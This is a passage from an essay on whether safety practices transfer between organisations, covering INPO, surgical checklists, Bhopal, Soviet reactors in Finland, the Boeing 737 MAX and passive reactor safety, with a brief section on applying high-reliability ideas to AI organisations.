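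The argument about power distance is plausible, since operators who wait for instructions will report a problem late. The rest is harder to accept. Yamaç draws on other writers' descriptions of these cultures and has no safety data from plants. Finland is one of the most "feminine" countries in Hofstede's scores, and France scores high for both power distance and uncertainty avoidance. Both have run reactors for decades without a catastrophic release of radiation. Finland has too few reactors for its record to prove much, but France has more than 2,000 reactor-years of operation.

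Yamaç applies the theory to Chernobyl, using Ukraine's scores of 92 for power distance and 90 for uncertainty avoidance. Managers insisted on completing a test after the reactor's power had fallen far below the planned level, and the staff carried on, which looks like deference. The staff also left only 6 to 8 control rods in the core when the rules required 30, and they had switched off the emergency cooling. Yet elsewhere Yamaç associates high uncertainty avoidance with rigid obedience to rules. If the same score can explain both following and breaking rules, no accident can be evidence against the theory. The reactor's design also made its power rise as the cooling water boiled, which would have been dangerous with a crew from any country.

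In *Some Cultural Flavors of Safety Culture*, Wahlström notes that suppliers have exported reactors with little thought for local customs, and asks whether translating the manuals is enough. But he also describes distinct cultures at two plants in the same country, Finland's Olkiluoto and Loviisa, which have different types of reactor. He warns against treating everything as relative to culture, because then nobody could learn from another country.

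Yamaç himself acknowledges that an organisation's own values may compensate for those of the society around it, and Korean Air is the best example. Without relying on a national score, a new operator can test whether its crews will challenge a superior. It can ask a shift supervisor to make a deliberate mistake in the simulator and time how long the crew take to object. If they stay silent, it can retrain them and repeat the test before the reactor is fuelled.

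## Whether safety practices can be copied

Korean Air's recovery cannot show whether an operator can become reliable by copying another organisation's practices, because the airline changed too much at once. Two better-documented attempts had very different results. After the accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear utilities adopted methods from the nuclear navy, and their reactors ran far better in the following decades. Hospitals around the world began using a surgical checklist after deaths nearly halved in its first large study, but in Ontario it made little or no difference.

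### Three Mile Island and the nuclear navy

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the signs and cut back the emergency cooling. They found the problem after about twenty minutes, and the reactor had been running at low power, so the fuel survived. Nobody passed a clear warning to the crew at Three Mile Island. When a similar valve stuck open there in March 1979, the crew made the same mistake with a reactor that had been running near full power, and about half the core melted.

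Before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear utilities learned little from each other. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), quotes industry officials who remembered each company as an "island unto itself". A presidential commission on the accident told the industry to set and police its own standards, and that December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

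INPO hired many of its early staff from the nuclear navy, and they were used to long training, strict procedures and frequent inspection by outsiders. Its first president, Eugene Wilkinson, had been the first captain of the first nuclear submarine. Jeff Place, who now leads INPO's work with the utilities, also began his career in the submarine force (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*).

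The navy learned some of its own discipline from a disaster. Between 1915 and 1963 it lost a submarine outside combat about every three years, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which looked in 2011 for models the oil industry might copy. After the nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the navy set up a programme called SUBSAFE to keep hulls watertight, and it has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine since. Under the programme, managers responsible for cost and schedule may choose only among designs that a separate technical authority has approved, and a third group checks that everyone complies.

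The navy did lose the submarine *Scorpion* in 1968. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper that applies the lessons of past disasters to artificial intelligence, counts the *Scorpion* as covered by the safety programme but reports that the navy had cut safety work from the submarine's overhaul to get it back to sea sooner. The cause of the sinking is still disputed, but the case shows that an organisation can have an excellent safety programme and skip it when in a hurry.

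### How INPO works

INPO's main tool is *peer review*, in which people who run one plant inspect another. In 2010 a typical team had about 20 members. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that inspection only. They studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site, and took another week or two to write up and review the results. They also watched the operators handle simulated emergencies. INPO avoided writing its reports as checklists so that plants would not treat safety as box-ticking.

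Each plant received a grade from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 nuclear utilities in a private room and showed them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain the grade on the spot. A plant with a 5 had to shut down, and INPO had not given that grade since the late 1980s. At the conference dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1.

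Chief executives cared about each other's grades because another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them, which is why Rees called them hostages of each other. The utilities' shared insurer also charged plants with better grades lower premiums, and a company that left INPO would probably have lost its insurance. The NRC added to the pressure because it could close a plant. INPO keeps its grades from the public, but it makes sure the NRC learns of any violation that a utility has failed to report.

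INPO used these powers together at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems, including employees asleep on the job. The utility's response did not satisfy INPO, which sent more inspectors and more letters. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down, and a panel convened by INPO condemned the company's plan for restarting it. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988, more than three years after the first reports, even though a powerful regulator had been ready to act. According to the oil spill commission, this was when the industry learned to take INPO seriously.

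The system needs many experienced people. In the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), INPO said it had an annual budget of about $110 million and a staff of about 375, including those on loan, and expected its members to lend another 650 people for short assignments in 2025. A country with one nuclear plant could translate INPO's manuals, but it would have no other plants to borrow inspectors from.

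### Whether INPO made the difference

American reactors can supply a much larger share of their maximum output than they could in 1980. This share, called the *capability factor*, rose by nearly 20 percentage points between 1980 and 1997, to 81.6 per cent, according to PNNL, a US national laboratory. The median plant is now above 93 per cent.

The blogger Jack Devanney gives INPO much of the credit but thinks that utilities in the 1980s also ran their plants harder because demand had caught up with an oversupply of power stations. Higher demand would explain a rise in the *capacity factor*, which measures what a plant generates, but not the rise in capability, which depends on whether the plant could have run.

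These are measures of reliability, and the evidence on safety is less direct. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry*, published by the industry's lobby group, NEI, reports that better equipment and fewer disturbances have cut risk by a factor of three to seven, according to the NRC's risk models. The models may be right, but accident counts can't confirm them. American power reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another meltdown. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as one meltdown per 1,500 reactor-years.

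It is also hard to say how much of the improvement is due to INPO. Every American nuclear utility joined, leaving no similar companies for comparison. The NRC also became stricter after 1979, companies gained experience, and some of the worst plants closed. Peach Bottom is better evidence than the averages because INPO found a problem there and helped to remove the managers responsible.

INPO did not catch everything. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid from leaking coolant had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The plant's owner had belonged to INPO for more than twenty years. In 2003, INPO started special visits to look for such leaks. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, has accused both INPO and the NRC of inspecting some plants too gently, and questions whether a body funded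 by the companies it inspects can be impartial.

### Copying INPO

After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, the world's nuclear operators set up their own version of INPO, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). It adopted INPO's peer reviews, incident sharing and visits to plants that ask for help, but did not at first grade plants. *Post Fukushima WANO*, a presentation by its managing director, George Felgate, lists the changes WANO planned after the Fukushima accident, including a grade for each plant, a review every four years, reviews of head offices, and some attention to design. A plant's height above the sea is part of its design, so earlier reviewers could have approved of how TEPCO ran Fukushima Daiichi without considering a tsunami.

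By 2018 WANO was giving each plant a confidential rating and had reviewed every member's head office at least once, according to Nuclear Plant Journal (2018). It still has far less power over its members than INPO has over its own. Nuclear Engineering International's *Building on the past* describes WANO membership as voluntary, though members commit to certain standards. WANO's members have different regulators and insurers, and governments own many of them. If a state-owned company gets a poor rating, nobody outside that government can dismiss its managers.

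WANO also depends on its members getting along. Several utilities moved from its Moscow centre to its Paris centre because of the war in Ukraine, and INPO has lent staff to help the Paris centre handle the extra plants. American export controls have limited which documents INPO can share abroad.

INPO runs WANO's Atlanta centre, which also covers South Africa, Romania, the United Arab Emirates and some Chinese plants. It helped all four reactors at Barakah move from construction to operation. Place told Gallier that INPO does "exactly" the same work at Koeberg in South Africa as at Byron in Illinois. The inspectors may well do the same things at both plants, but a bad report has different consequences for a South African state company than for an Illinois utility.

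The oil industry had a chance to copy INPO after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, in which a well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The commission that investigated the disaster recommended a similar safety institute. It warned, however, that oil companies keep moving to new kinds of site and compete on technology they want to keep secret, while nuclear plants stay in one place and use a few well-known designs. It also insisted that the institute be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, which had lobbied against safety rules. In 2011 the industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety inside the American Petroleum Institute, but separate from its lobbying staff.

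An operator's safety also depends on its surroundings. The commission reported that from 2004 to 2009, offshore workers died at more than four times the rate per hour worked in US waters as in European waters, even though many of the same companies worked in both. Differences in the work may account for some of the gap. But these companies already had European practices and people who knew how to use them, and that did not make their American operations as safe.

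### The surgical checklist

Surgery offers a better test than nuclear power because deaths are common enough to count. In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a 19-item checklist for operating theatres. The team stops before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. They confirm who the patient is, what the operation is and where to cut, ask about allergies and antibiotics, introduce themselves, and count the sponges and needles.

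Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tried it in eight hospitals, in Toronto, New Delhi, Amman, Auckland, Manila, London, Seattle and Ifakara, a town in Tanzania. They compared patients before and after each hospital introduced the list. Five years later, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, did the same for a whole province that had told its hospitals to adopt checklists, using the three months before and after each hospital did so:

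| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Operations before | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Operations after | 3,955 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11% before, 7% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

The first study was encouraging for poorer countries. Deaths fell from 2.1 to 1.0 per cent in the four lower-income hospitals and from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent in the four richer ones. The fall in the richer hospitals could have been due to chance, although complications fell clearly in both groups. The surgeon Atul Gawande, one of the study's leaders, said there should be "no time wasted" in introducing checklists. Britain, Ireland, Jordan and the Philippines already had national programmes when the study appeared, according to Harvard's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third*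 (2009).

The Ontario result was unexpected, and it is hard to dismiss because the study was large. The percentages in the eight-hospital study amount to about 56 deaths before the checklist and 32 after. If we treat the patients as independent, these numbers are compatible with a true fall in deaths of 17 to 65 per cent. Ontario had about 780 deaths before and 690 after, which is compatible with anything from a 17 per cent fall to a 1 per cent rise. The two ranges meet only at about a 17 per cent fall, so the checklist probably had less effect on deaths in Ontario than in the eight hospitals.

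### The list or the way hospitals introduced it

Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, thought that many Ontario teams had not really used the surgical checklist. He called the hospitals' reported compliance of close to 100 per cent unlikely, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. A hospital can report full compliance even if a nurse ticks every box while the surgeon is still washing.

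Suppose the list cuts deaths by 47 per cent, as in the first study, when a team uses it properly, and has no effect otherwise. Deaths in Ontario fell by about 8.5 per cent, which would mean that teams used it properly in fewer than one operation in five. Compliance that poor is possible but rather extreme, and other explanations may account for part of the difference.

Ontario's hospitals may have had less to gain from the checklist. A study of a Chilean hospital, *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation and its impact*, found almost 30 per cent lower odds of death after the hospital adopted the checklist, and suggests that it helps most where care is not yet very good. But the richer hospitals in the first study started with a death rate only slightly above Ontario's.

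The first study may also have exaggerated the effect, because it had no comparison group and the staff knew researchers were watching them. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* points out that results improved even though teams did not complete every item. This led to a debate about whether the list itself or the accompanying change in culture had saved lives. If the researchers' attention made people more careful, another hospital would not get the same benefit from the list alone.

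Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national patient-safety programme, and its results look much better than Ontario's. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reviews such studies, including one by Ramsay and colleagues (2019) that covered every acute hospital in Scotland from 2000 to 2014. The surgical death rate fell by 0.003 percentage points a year before the checklist and by 0.069 points a year while hospitals were introducing it. Patients who did not have surgery showed no similar improvement, so better hospital care in general is unlikely to explain the change. The checklist was associated with 37 per cent fewer deaths, but the study can't separate its effect from that of the rest of the programme.

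A buyer of safety practices may not need to separate the effect of a checklist from the effect of the training that comes with it. The evidence fits the view that a checklist works when a hospital also puts effort into training people to use it, and does little when staff are only told to use it. Comparing Ontario with Scotland can't prove this because they differ in too many other ways. A fair test would give the same checklist to two groups of hospitals and train the staff in only one group.

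### Form and ability

An outsider can write down the steps of a safety practice, but the practice also depends on abilities that people have to acquire. The surgical checklist is 19 items on a sheet of paper. Using it well takes a team who stop and listen, and a nurse who will tell a surgeon that the scan on the wall belongs to someone else. An organisation can adopt the written steps in an afternoon, but it may then be worse off than before, because managers see a completed checklist and stop looking for problems.

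The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) transferred some of the ability to run plants safely because it moved people between companies as well as sharing documents. An engineer who spends 18 months inspecting other companies' plants returns having seen how the best ones handle a faulty pump. The inspectors also watch how a crew responds to a simulated emergency, which is harder to fake than a maintenance record.

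Researchers have tried to measure whether surgical teams carry out the checks on a safety checklist or only read them aloud. *Implementation of World Health Organization behaviorally anchored rating scale and checklist utilization* describes a scale observers use to rate a team's behavior during the checklist, and reports promising results from its use in poorer countries. A hospital can also count how often the checklist delays or stops an operation. If it never does in thousands of operations, the teams are probably just reading it aloud.

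### High-reliability programmes in hospitals

Some hospitals have tried to become high-reliability organisations by applying the five principles that researchers drew from places such as aircraft carriers. *HRO Has Prominent History* (Roberts, 2003) describes several early attempts, including a children's hospital in California that used a related model to reorganise its intensive care unit in 1989. The model's five parts were regular audits, rewards for safe behaviour, comparison with the best in the field, awareness of risk, and letting the most expert person decide. Roberts calls the result a success but gives no figures.

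Genesis Health System, which runs five hospitals in Iowa, reported that its rate of *serious safety events* fell steadily to zero over nine years. These events are departures from the normal standard of care that reach a patient and cause more than minor temporary harm. If the figures are right, the hospitals gradually became much safer.

Genesis did not compare itself with hospitals that had no such programme. Its own specialists decided which incidents counted, and they could only judge those that staff reported. It gave doctors no formal training in reporting, so nurses usually did it for them. The steady fall to zero may therefore reflect safer care, or incidents that were not reported or counted. An outside review of a random sample of patient records would help to show which.

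In 2001 BP started a programme that applied high-reliability ideas to its refineries, with the stated aim of keeping them running rather than improving safety. In March 2005 an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people. The programme may not have reached that refinery by then.

Even the organisations that inspired these programmes can lapse quickly. Roberts gives the example of the submarine USS *Greeneville*, which surfaced under a Japanese fishing boat in 2001. The sonar operator and another crew member had a duty to question their captain's actions but did not. In her view, the submarine went from high to low reliability within hours.

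### The same dispute about artificial intelligence

People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to argue about whether these practices would help them. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich says he thinks that people and AI systems in high-risk uses must together work as a high-reliability organisation, and that nobody should use the technology where this is impossible. His example is face recognition by the South Wales police, which produced 2,451 false alarms and 234 correct matches at 15 public events. Staff with time to check each alarm could cope with that error rate, but it would be unmanageable for an officer with a body camera facing someone who may be armed.

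Sceptics reply that most of the practices would not carry over. Pilots and surgeons do well-understood tasks many times and soon learn when something has gone wrong, so they can write useful checklists. AI researchers often can't, because they are doing something new. If a company adopts expensive routines that don't fit its work, its staff may follow them only superficially and get used to ignoring them. This is a reasonable worry about research, but it applies less to routine work such as controlling who can change a system already in use.

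Kroll and colleagues agree with Dietterich that organisations matter as much as technology, but warn companies not to treat safety culture as a component they can install. They mention experiments in which a group appointed someone to argue against its plans. This had little effect when the other members knew the objections were only part of the procedure. An official critic needs independence, access to information and some power over the decision. The organisation also has to agree beforehand to accept a delay or a loss when the critic turns out to be right.

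## What design can and cannot do for a less experienced operator

A seller who finds skills and habits hard to pass on can try to design equipment that depends on them less. Engineers can add automatic shutdowns, wider safety margins or a stronger building around a reactor, all of which come with the equipment. The best evidence of how much this helps comes from cases where different operators ran nearly the same technology.

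### Bhopal and Institute

The American company Union Carbide made methyl isocyanate (MIC), which is used to make pesticides, at Institute, West Virginia. From 1980 its Indian subsidiary also made MIC at a plant of similar design in Bhopal. MIC is poisonous to breathe, boils at 39°C and gives off heat when it reacts with water. Both plants stored large amounts of it in tanks.

On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate at a plant in Bhopal. Union Carbide has blamed a saboteur, while others blame careless washing of pipes. The tank heated up, and more than 40 tons of the chemical escaped into the poor neighbourhoods around the plant. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) puts the immediate deaths at close to 3,800. Tyabji's *Hazard Concerns* (2012) cites estimates that the eventual toll was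 above 20,000.

The plant had four defences against such a leak, and none worked properly. Refrigeration would have slowed the reaction, but staff had moved the coolant to another part of the plant. The scrubber that should have neutralised the gas was switched off. The flare tower, meant to burn whatever got past the scrubber, was out of service because of a corroded pipe. The last defence, a water curtain system, was also corroded and too small for a leak of this size.

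Some of the plant's weaknesses dated from its design. Union Carbide's engineers in West Virginia specified the minimum instruments "suiting Indian conditions". According to Tyabji, they chose compressed-air controls on the grounds that electronic parts were not available in India. The Institute plant had computerised alarms, but Bhopal's managers relied on workers to notice leaks when their eyes stung, although the company's handling rules forbade this. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) reports that the subsidiary built the vent system from carbon steel, although the approved standard was stainless steel.

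The parent company chose the size of the tanks at Bhopal. The Indian managers had wanted to store only the small amount of MIC needed for the next stage of production. Headquarters wanted to sell MIC to other companies in Asia, and its engineers could reuse the tank design from its plant at Institute. Copying the original plant made Bhopal more dangerous than it would have been under the local managers' plan.

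The plant was also losing money. By 1984 it was making about a quarter of the pesticide its licence allowed, and the subsidiary had cut staff heavily. The National Research Council adds that local officials knew of some of the safety problems but feared losing a large employer. In November 1984 Union Carbide told the subsidiary to close the plant and prepare it for sale.

The safety record of Union Carbide's plant at Institute does not show that the technology was safe when Americans ran it. Jackson Browning, the company's vice-president for safety, claimed after the disaster that it was. *The Crime of Union Carbide*, a campaigners' account, describes how he defended the plant by pointing to its eighteen years of safe operation. By the rule of three, eighteen years without a disaster are compatible with an average of one every six years. In August 1985, soon after the plant had resumed production,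 it released a cloud of aldicarb oxime, another pesticide ingredient, and more than 130 people needed treatment.

That chemical was less dangerous than MIC, and nobody died. But Institute's records listed 28 leaks of MIC between 1980 and 1984. *Rethinking Bhopal* reports that in September 1984, less than three months before the disaster, Union Carbide's managers received a survey listing major safety concerns at Institute's MIC unit. In 2008, when Bayer owned the plant, an explosion killed two workers and threw a 2,500 kg tank across the site. An MIC tank stood 30 metres away, and the debris went in the other direction only by chance.

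Institute handled MIC for about 45 years without a catastrophe, while Bhopal had one in its first five. If the two plants had been equally dangerous, a single catastrophe would have had about a one in ten chance of falling in Bhopal's five years. The accident records alone are fairly weak evidence that Bhopal was worse, and the four failed defences are much stronger evidence. But equipment, staffing, money and regulation all differed between the plants, so the comparison can't show how much each mattered. The number of deaths also depended on how many people lived next to the plant.

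Other manufacturers removed the danger through design. DuPont developed a process that used up MIC as fast as it made it, so there was no tank to leak. Engineers call removing a hazard instead of guarding against it *inherent safety*, and it protects a plant's neighbours whether or not the plant is well run. The owners of the Institute plant studied such methods for decades but kept rejecting them, partly because of cost. They didn't stop using MIC there until 2011.

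### Soviet reactors in Finland and elsewhere

The VVER-440 is a Soviet pressurised-water reactor that originally produced about 440 megawatts of electricity. Finland bought two for its first nuclear plant, at Loviisa on the south coast. BankTrack, a campaign group, says that Finland's economic ties obliged it to order from the Soviet Union, but that Finnish experts insisted on Western safety equipment.

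Standard VVER-440s have no full containment building and rely on sealed, connected compartments to hold back radioactive steam. According to Sjoblom and Toivola's *Operations experience in Finland*, the Finns demanded a gas-tight containment and more automation than the Soviet plants had. They also wanted emergency pumps and diesel generators in fours, so that any one could do the whole job. A Finnish company built the containment under licence from the American firm Westinghouse, with stores of ice to condense the steam from a burst pipe. Most of the instruments came from Siemens, but the systems for shutting down the reactor and moving its control rods were Russian, according to Lehtonen and Challamel's *Successful instrumentation & control upgrade at Loviisa*.

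Finland kept adding to the plant. Equipment installed between 1990 and 2004 to deal with a meltdown includes devices that burn off hydrogen and a way of cooling melted fuel inside the reactor vessel (Tuomisto, 2015). The current licence runs until 2050, according to the *History* page of Fortum, the plant's owner.

Finland was avoiding the weaknesses of the oldest standard VVER-440s, known as model 230, whose designers had planned only for leaks from a hole up to 32 millimetres across. The IAEA's *Ranking of safety issues for WWER-440 model 230 nuclear power plants* (1992) grouped about 1,300 findings from visits and design studies into 65 design problems and 32 operating problems. The reviewers thought the plants could fix most of the operating problems quickly, but many of the design problems might take years. A buyer therefore has good reason to settle the design before signing the contract.

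The later model 213 had better emergency cooling and could cope with the break of a main pipe. Four reactors give a rough comparison of performance. *Availability* is the share of its maximum output that a plant could have supplied, and *load factor* is the share it actually produced. The ten-year figures are simple averages of the annual data in World Nuclear Association's *Loviisa 1*, *Paks 4* and *Kola 4*, and in IAEA's *Armenian-2*:

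| Reactor | Availability, 1994–2003 | Availability, 2015–2024 | Lifetime load factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loviisa 1, Finland | 90% | 90% | 88% |
| Paks 4, Hungary | 88% | 90% | 89% |
| Kola 4, Russia | 68% | 84% | 73% |
| Armenian-2, Armenia | 55% (from 1996) | 65% | 66% |

Hungary got as much output from Paks 4, a standard Soviet reactor, as Finland got from its modified one at Loviisa, so Finland's additions can't be the reason for Loviisa's high output. Paks 4 had the lowest load factor of the plant's four reactors in 2024, according to World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Reactors in Hungary*, so it is not an unusually good example.

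Kola 4 is the same model as Paks 4 but has produced much less, partly because demand is weak in a region with more electricity than it needs (Kireeva, 2015). Availability should exclude the effect of weak demand, although an operator with no buyers has little reason to hurry its repairs. Kola's availability rose by 16 percentage points between the two periods, so the basic design had not held it back. Armenia's reactor is an older variant strengthened against earthquakes, and it stood idle from 1989 to 1995, so its low figures may have several causes.

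Experience probably mattered too. Loviisa 1, Finland's first power reactor, had an average load factor of only 71 per cent to the end of 1981, its fifth year. Paks 4, Hungary's fourth, averaged 89 per cent to the end of its fifth year.

These figures measure reliability, so they do not show the value of a containment, which adds nothing to a plant's output and helps only in a serious accident. Neither Loviisa nor the standard plants have had such an accident. Katona counts more than 1,200 reactor-years of safe operation for VVERs of all types in *Long-Term Operation of VVER Power Plants*. By the rule of three, the true rate of serious accidents could still be as high as one per 400 reactor-years. The case for the containment therefore rests on engineers' calculations of what would happen if a large pipe broke.

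The design of Finland's Loviisa plant also depended on the country's institutions. The plant got a containment structure because Finnish officials and engineers knew enough to ask for one and could argue with the Soviet Union about the details. Finnish companies supplied at least half of the project. A newcomer without that expertise could buy a copy of the plant but might not know which changes its own site needed or when to add more equipment.

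Every VVER-440 gives its operators extra time to think when something goes wrong, which is especially valuable to a crew that has not seen the problem before. The reactor holds a lot of water for its power, and Sjoblom and Toivola found that disturbances develop slowly because Soviet designers made many components larger than Western manufacturers would have. PNNL's *VVER-440 Model 230* describes even the oldest model as more forgiving in some respects than Western plants.

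### The Boeing 737 MAX

Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had very little time to react. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, so they produced extra lift when the nose pointed steeply upwards. This made the controls feel too light to meet certification rules, which Boeing corrected with software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System).

MCAS operated when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, the software tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. The software could move the tail by 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds. A pilot could reverse the movement with a thumb switch, but if the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS started again five seconds after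 the pilot released the switch.

Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation of MCAS and begin to respond within four seconds, in line with FAA guidance. It expected them to pull back on the control column and use the thumb switch. If the trouble persisted, it expected them to cut power to the tail's motor, as 737 pilots already learned to do when the tail moved without a command. Boeing therefore rated a false activation two levels below "catastrophic", which made it easier to accept a design that depended on one sensor. It also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the FAA's agreement.

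The assumption had already failed in one of Boeing's tests. A US congressional committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator test and had judged the result catastrophic. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the tail movement without simulating the sensor failure that might cause it. A faulty sensor could also make the captain's control column shake and set off airspeed and altitude warnings, so the crew would face several apparent problems at once.

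In October 2018 Lion Air mechanics fitted a used sensor that read 21 degrees too high. On the next flight MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, the crew cut power to the tail motor and flew on to Jakarta, but left important details out of their report. A different crew flew the aircraft the next morning. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, who did not counter it strongly enough. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing everyone aboard.

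In March 2019 a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX just after take-off. Boeing had already told airlines how to respond, and the crew did cut power to the motor. But the engines were still at take-off thrust, and the aircraft was soon flying too fast for the pilots to turn the tail back with the hand wheel. They apparently switched the motor on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people aboard died.

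People still disagree about how much the pilots' training mattered. William Langewiesche, a journalist and former pilot, argued in the *New York Times Magazine* in 2019 that competent crews would have coped, and blamed poor pilot training at fast-growing airlines. Some evidence supports him. Lion Air's first officer had struggled in training and was slow to find the right checklist. Ethiopian Airlines' first officer had only 361 flight hours, and his crew never reduced the engine thrust. American and French investigators later objected that Ethiopia's final report included too little about the crew's performance.

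Chesley Sullenberger, the American captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, took the other side. He had tried the failure in a simulator and told Congress that he could see how the crews had run out of time. The Ethiopian captain was experienced, with more than 8,000 flying hours. Both sides can cite the Lion Air crew who landed safely, because that crew showed that pilots could recover, but they had a third person to help. No American airline crew is known to have faced the same failure, so nobody knows whether one would have done better.

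Whichever side is right, Boeing had to make the aircraft safe, because it knew which airlines it was selling to. Company messages that came out in 2020 showed that Lion Air had considered simulator training for the MAX in 2017, but Boeing had persuaded it that the training was unnecessary.

The chance of a crash per flight is the chance of the fault multiplied by the chance that the crew fails to recover:

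$$P(\text{crash}) = P(\text{fault}) \times P(\text{no recovery})$$

Removing a fault does the most good where training is weakest. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a false activation happens once in a million flights. An airline whose crews recover 99 times in 100 would have one crash per 100 million flights, and an airline whose crews recover half the time would have one per 2 million. If better software made the fault a thousand times rarer, the second airline's rate would fall to one per 2 billion. The first airline would still have 50 times fewer crashes from this fault, but the difference would hardly matter.

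The FAA let the Boeing 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, after 20 months on the ground. The new flight-control software compares both angle-of-attack sensors, acts only once each time they show the nose too high, and can't overpower a pilot who pulls back on the column. The FAA also required simulator training.

### Passive safety

*Passive safety* is protection that works through gravity, convection or structure, without operator action or external power. It matters most for reactors because their fuel goes on producing heat after the chain reaction stops. A standard approximation for this *decay heat* is

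$$\frac{P}{P_0} \approx 0.066\left[t^{-0.2} - (t+T)^{-0.2}\right]$$

where *P*₀ is the reactor's full power, *T* is how long it had been running and *t* is the time since shutdown, both in seconds. After a year of operation this gives:

| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Large reactor (3,400 MW of heat) | Small reactor (250 MW of heat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.1% | 37 MW | 2.7 MW |
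| 1 day | 0.5% | 16 MW | 1.2 MW |
| 3 days | 0.3% | 11 MW | 0.8 MW |
| 30 days | 0.1% | 5 MW | 0.3 MW |

Older plants remove this heat with pumps that need electricity. If the grid fails, diesel generators have to start, and in some accidents the crew must also open valves or switch to another source of water. A crew can also mistakenly cut back cooling that is working, as happened at Three Mile Island.

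Westinghouse's AP1000, a large reactor now running in China and the United States, needs none of these actions for the first 72 hours. Valves open automatically, and water flows into the reactor from tanks above it. Steam rises and condenses on the inside of the steel containment, while water from a tank on the roof runs down the outside and cools it. After three days somebody has to refill the roof tank. Removing 11 megawatts of heat by boiling takes about 18 tonnes of water an hour, so the operator still needs a pump, a water supply and a passable road.

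A small reactor produces less decay heat and also loses it more easily. Halving a reactor's dimensions cuts its volume to an eighth but its surface only to a quarter, so each unit of heat has twice as much surface to escape through. The American company NuScale places its small reactors in a shared pool designed to cool them for as long as necessary without power or added water.

In 2023 engineers at the HTR-PM plant in Shandong, China, tested the idea by cutting power to the cooling systems of two small working gas-cooled reactors, each producing up to 200 megawatts of heat. Both cooled down naturally, without emergency cooling. The test is much stronger evidence than a calculation, but it applies only to that design, which spreads heat-resistant fuel thinly through a large core.

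Passive equipment can also fail. Reactor 1 at Fukushima Daiichi had a cooling system that worked by natural circulation, with steam rising to a tank of water and flowing back as liquid. The crew had been turning it on and off to stop the reactor from cooling too quickly, and it was off when the tsunami cut the power. Its valves needed electricity, and the instruments that showed their position had also lost power. Managers believed for hours that the system was working. Nobody on the shift had used it in real operation before that day, so the crew could not easily tell from its steam whether it was running.

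Passive systems can also be harder to check than pumps. Gravity and rising warm water drive the flow much less strongly than a pump does, so a little trapped gas or dirt can stop it. An operator can start a pump every month and measure what it delivers, but may be able to test a passive system fully only under conditions close to an accident. The operator therefore needs inspectors who understand the system well enough to know what to measure instead.

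Some work remains no matter how well a reactor cools itself. Guards have to keep out attackers, and managers have to watch for sabotage by their own staff. The country has to account for its nuclear material and store used fuel for decades. Some small reactors need fuel with a higher share of fissile uranium than ordinary reactors use, and few countries can make it. Replacing one large plant with small reactors at several sites would also create more places to guard.

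Emergency planning may become easier because a small reactor holds less radioactive material. In 2023 the US NRC approved a rule that lets operators of small reactors plan for a smaller area if their analysis supports it. A country that adopts a similar rule needs a regulator able to check that analysis, which is difficult if the country is licensing its first reactor. If the analysis is wrong, people living outside the smaller area may have to evacuate without a plan.

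Passive safety helps a newcomer most in the first hours and days of an accident, when an inexperienced crew is most likely to make a mistake. It helps much less with decades of maintenance and inspection.

### The dams at Derna

A dam has even fewer moving parts than a passive reactor. In the 1970s a Yugoslav company built two dams of rock and clay in the valley above Derna, a port city in eastern Libya, to protect the city from floods. On the night of 10 September 2023, during Storm Daniel, the upper dam gave way. The water destroyed the lower dam and swept through the middle of the city. Estimates of the death toll start at nearly 6,000.

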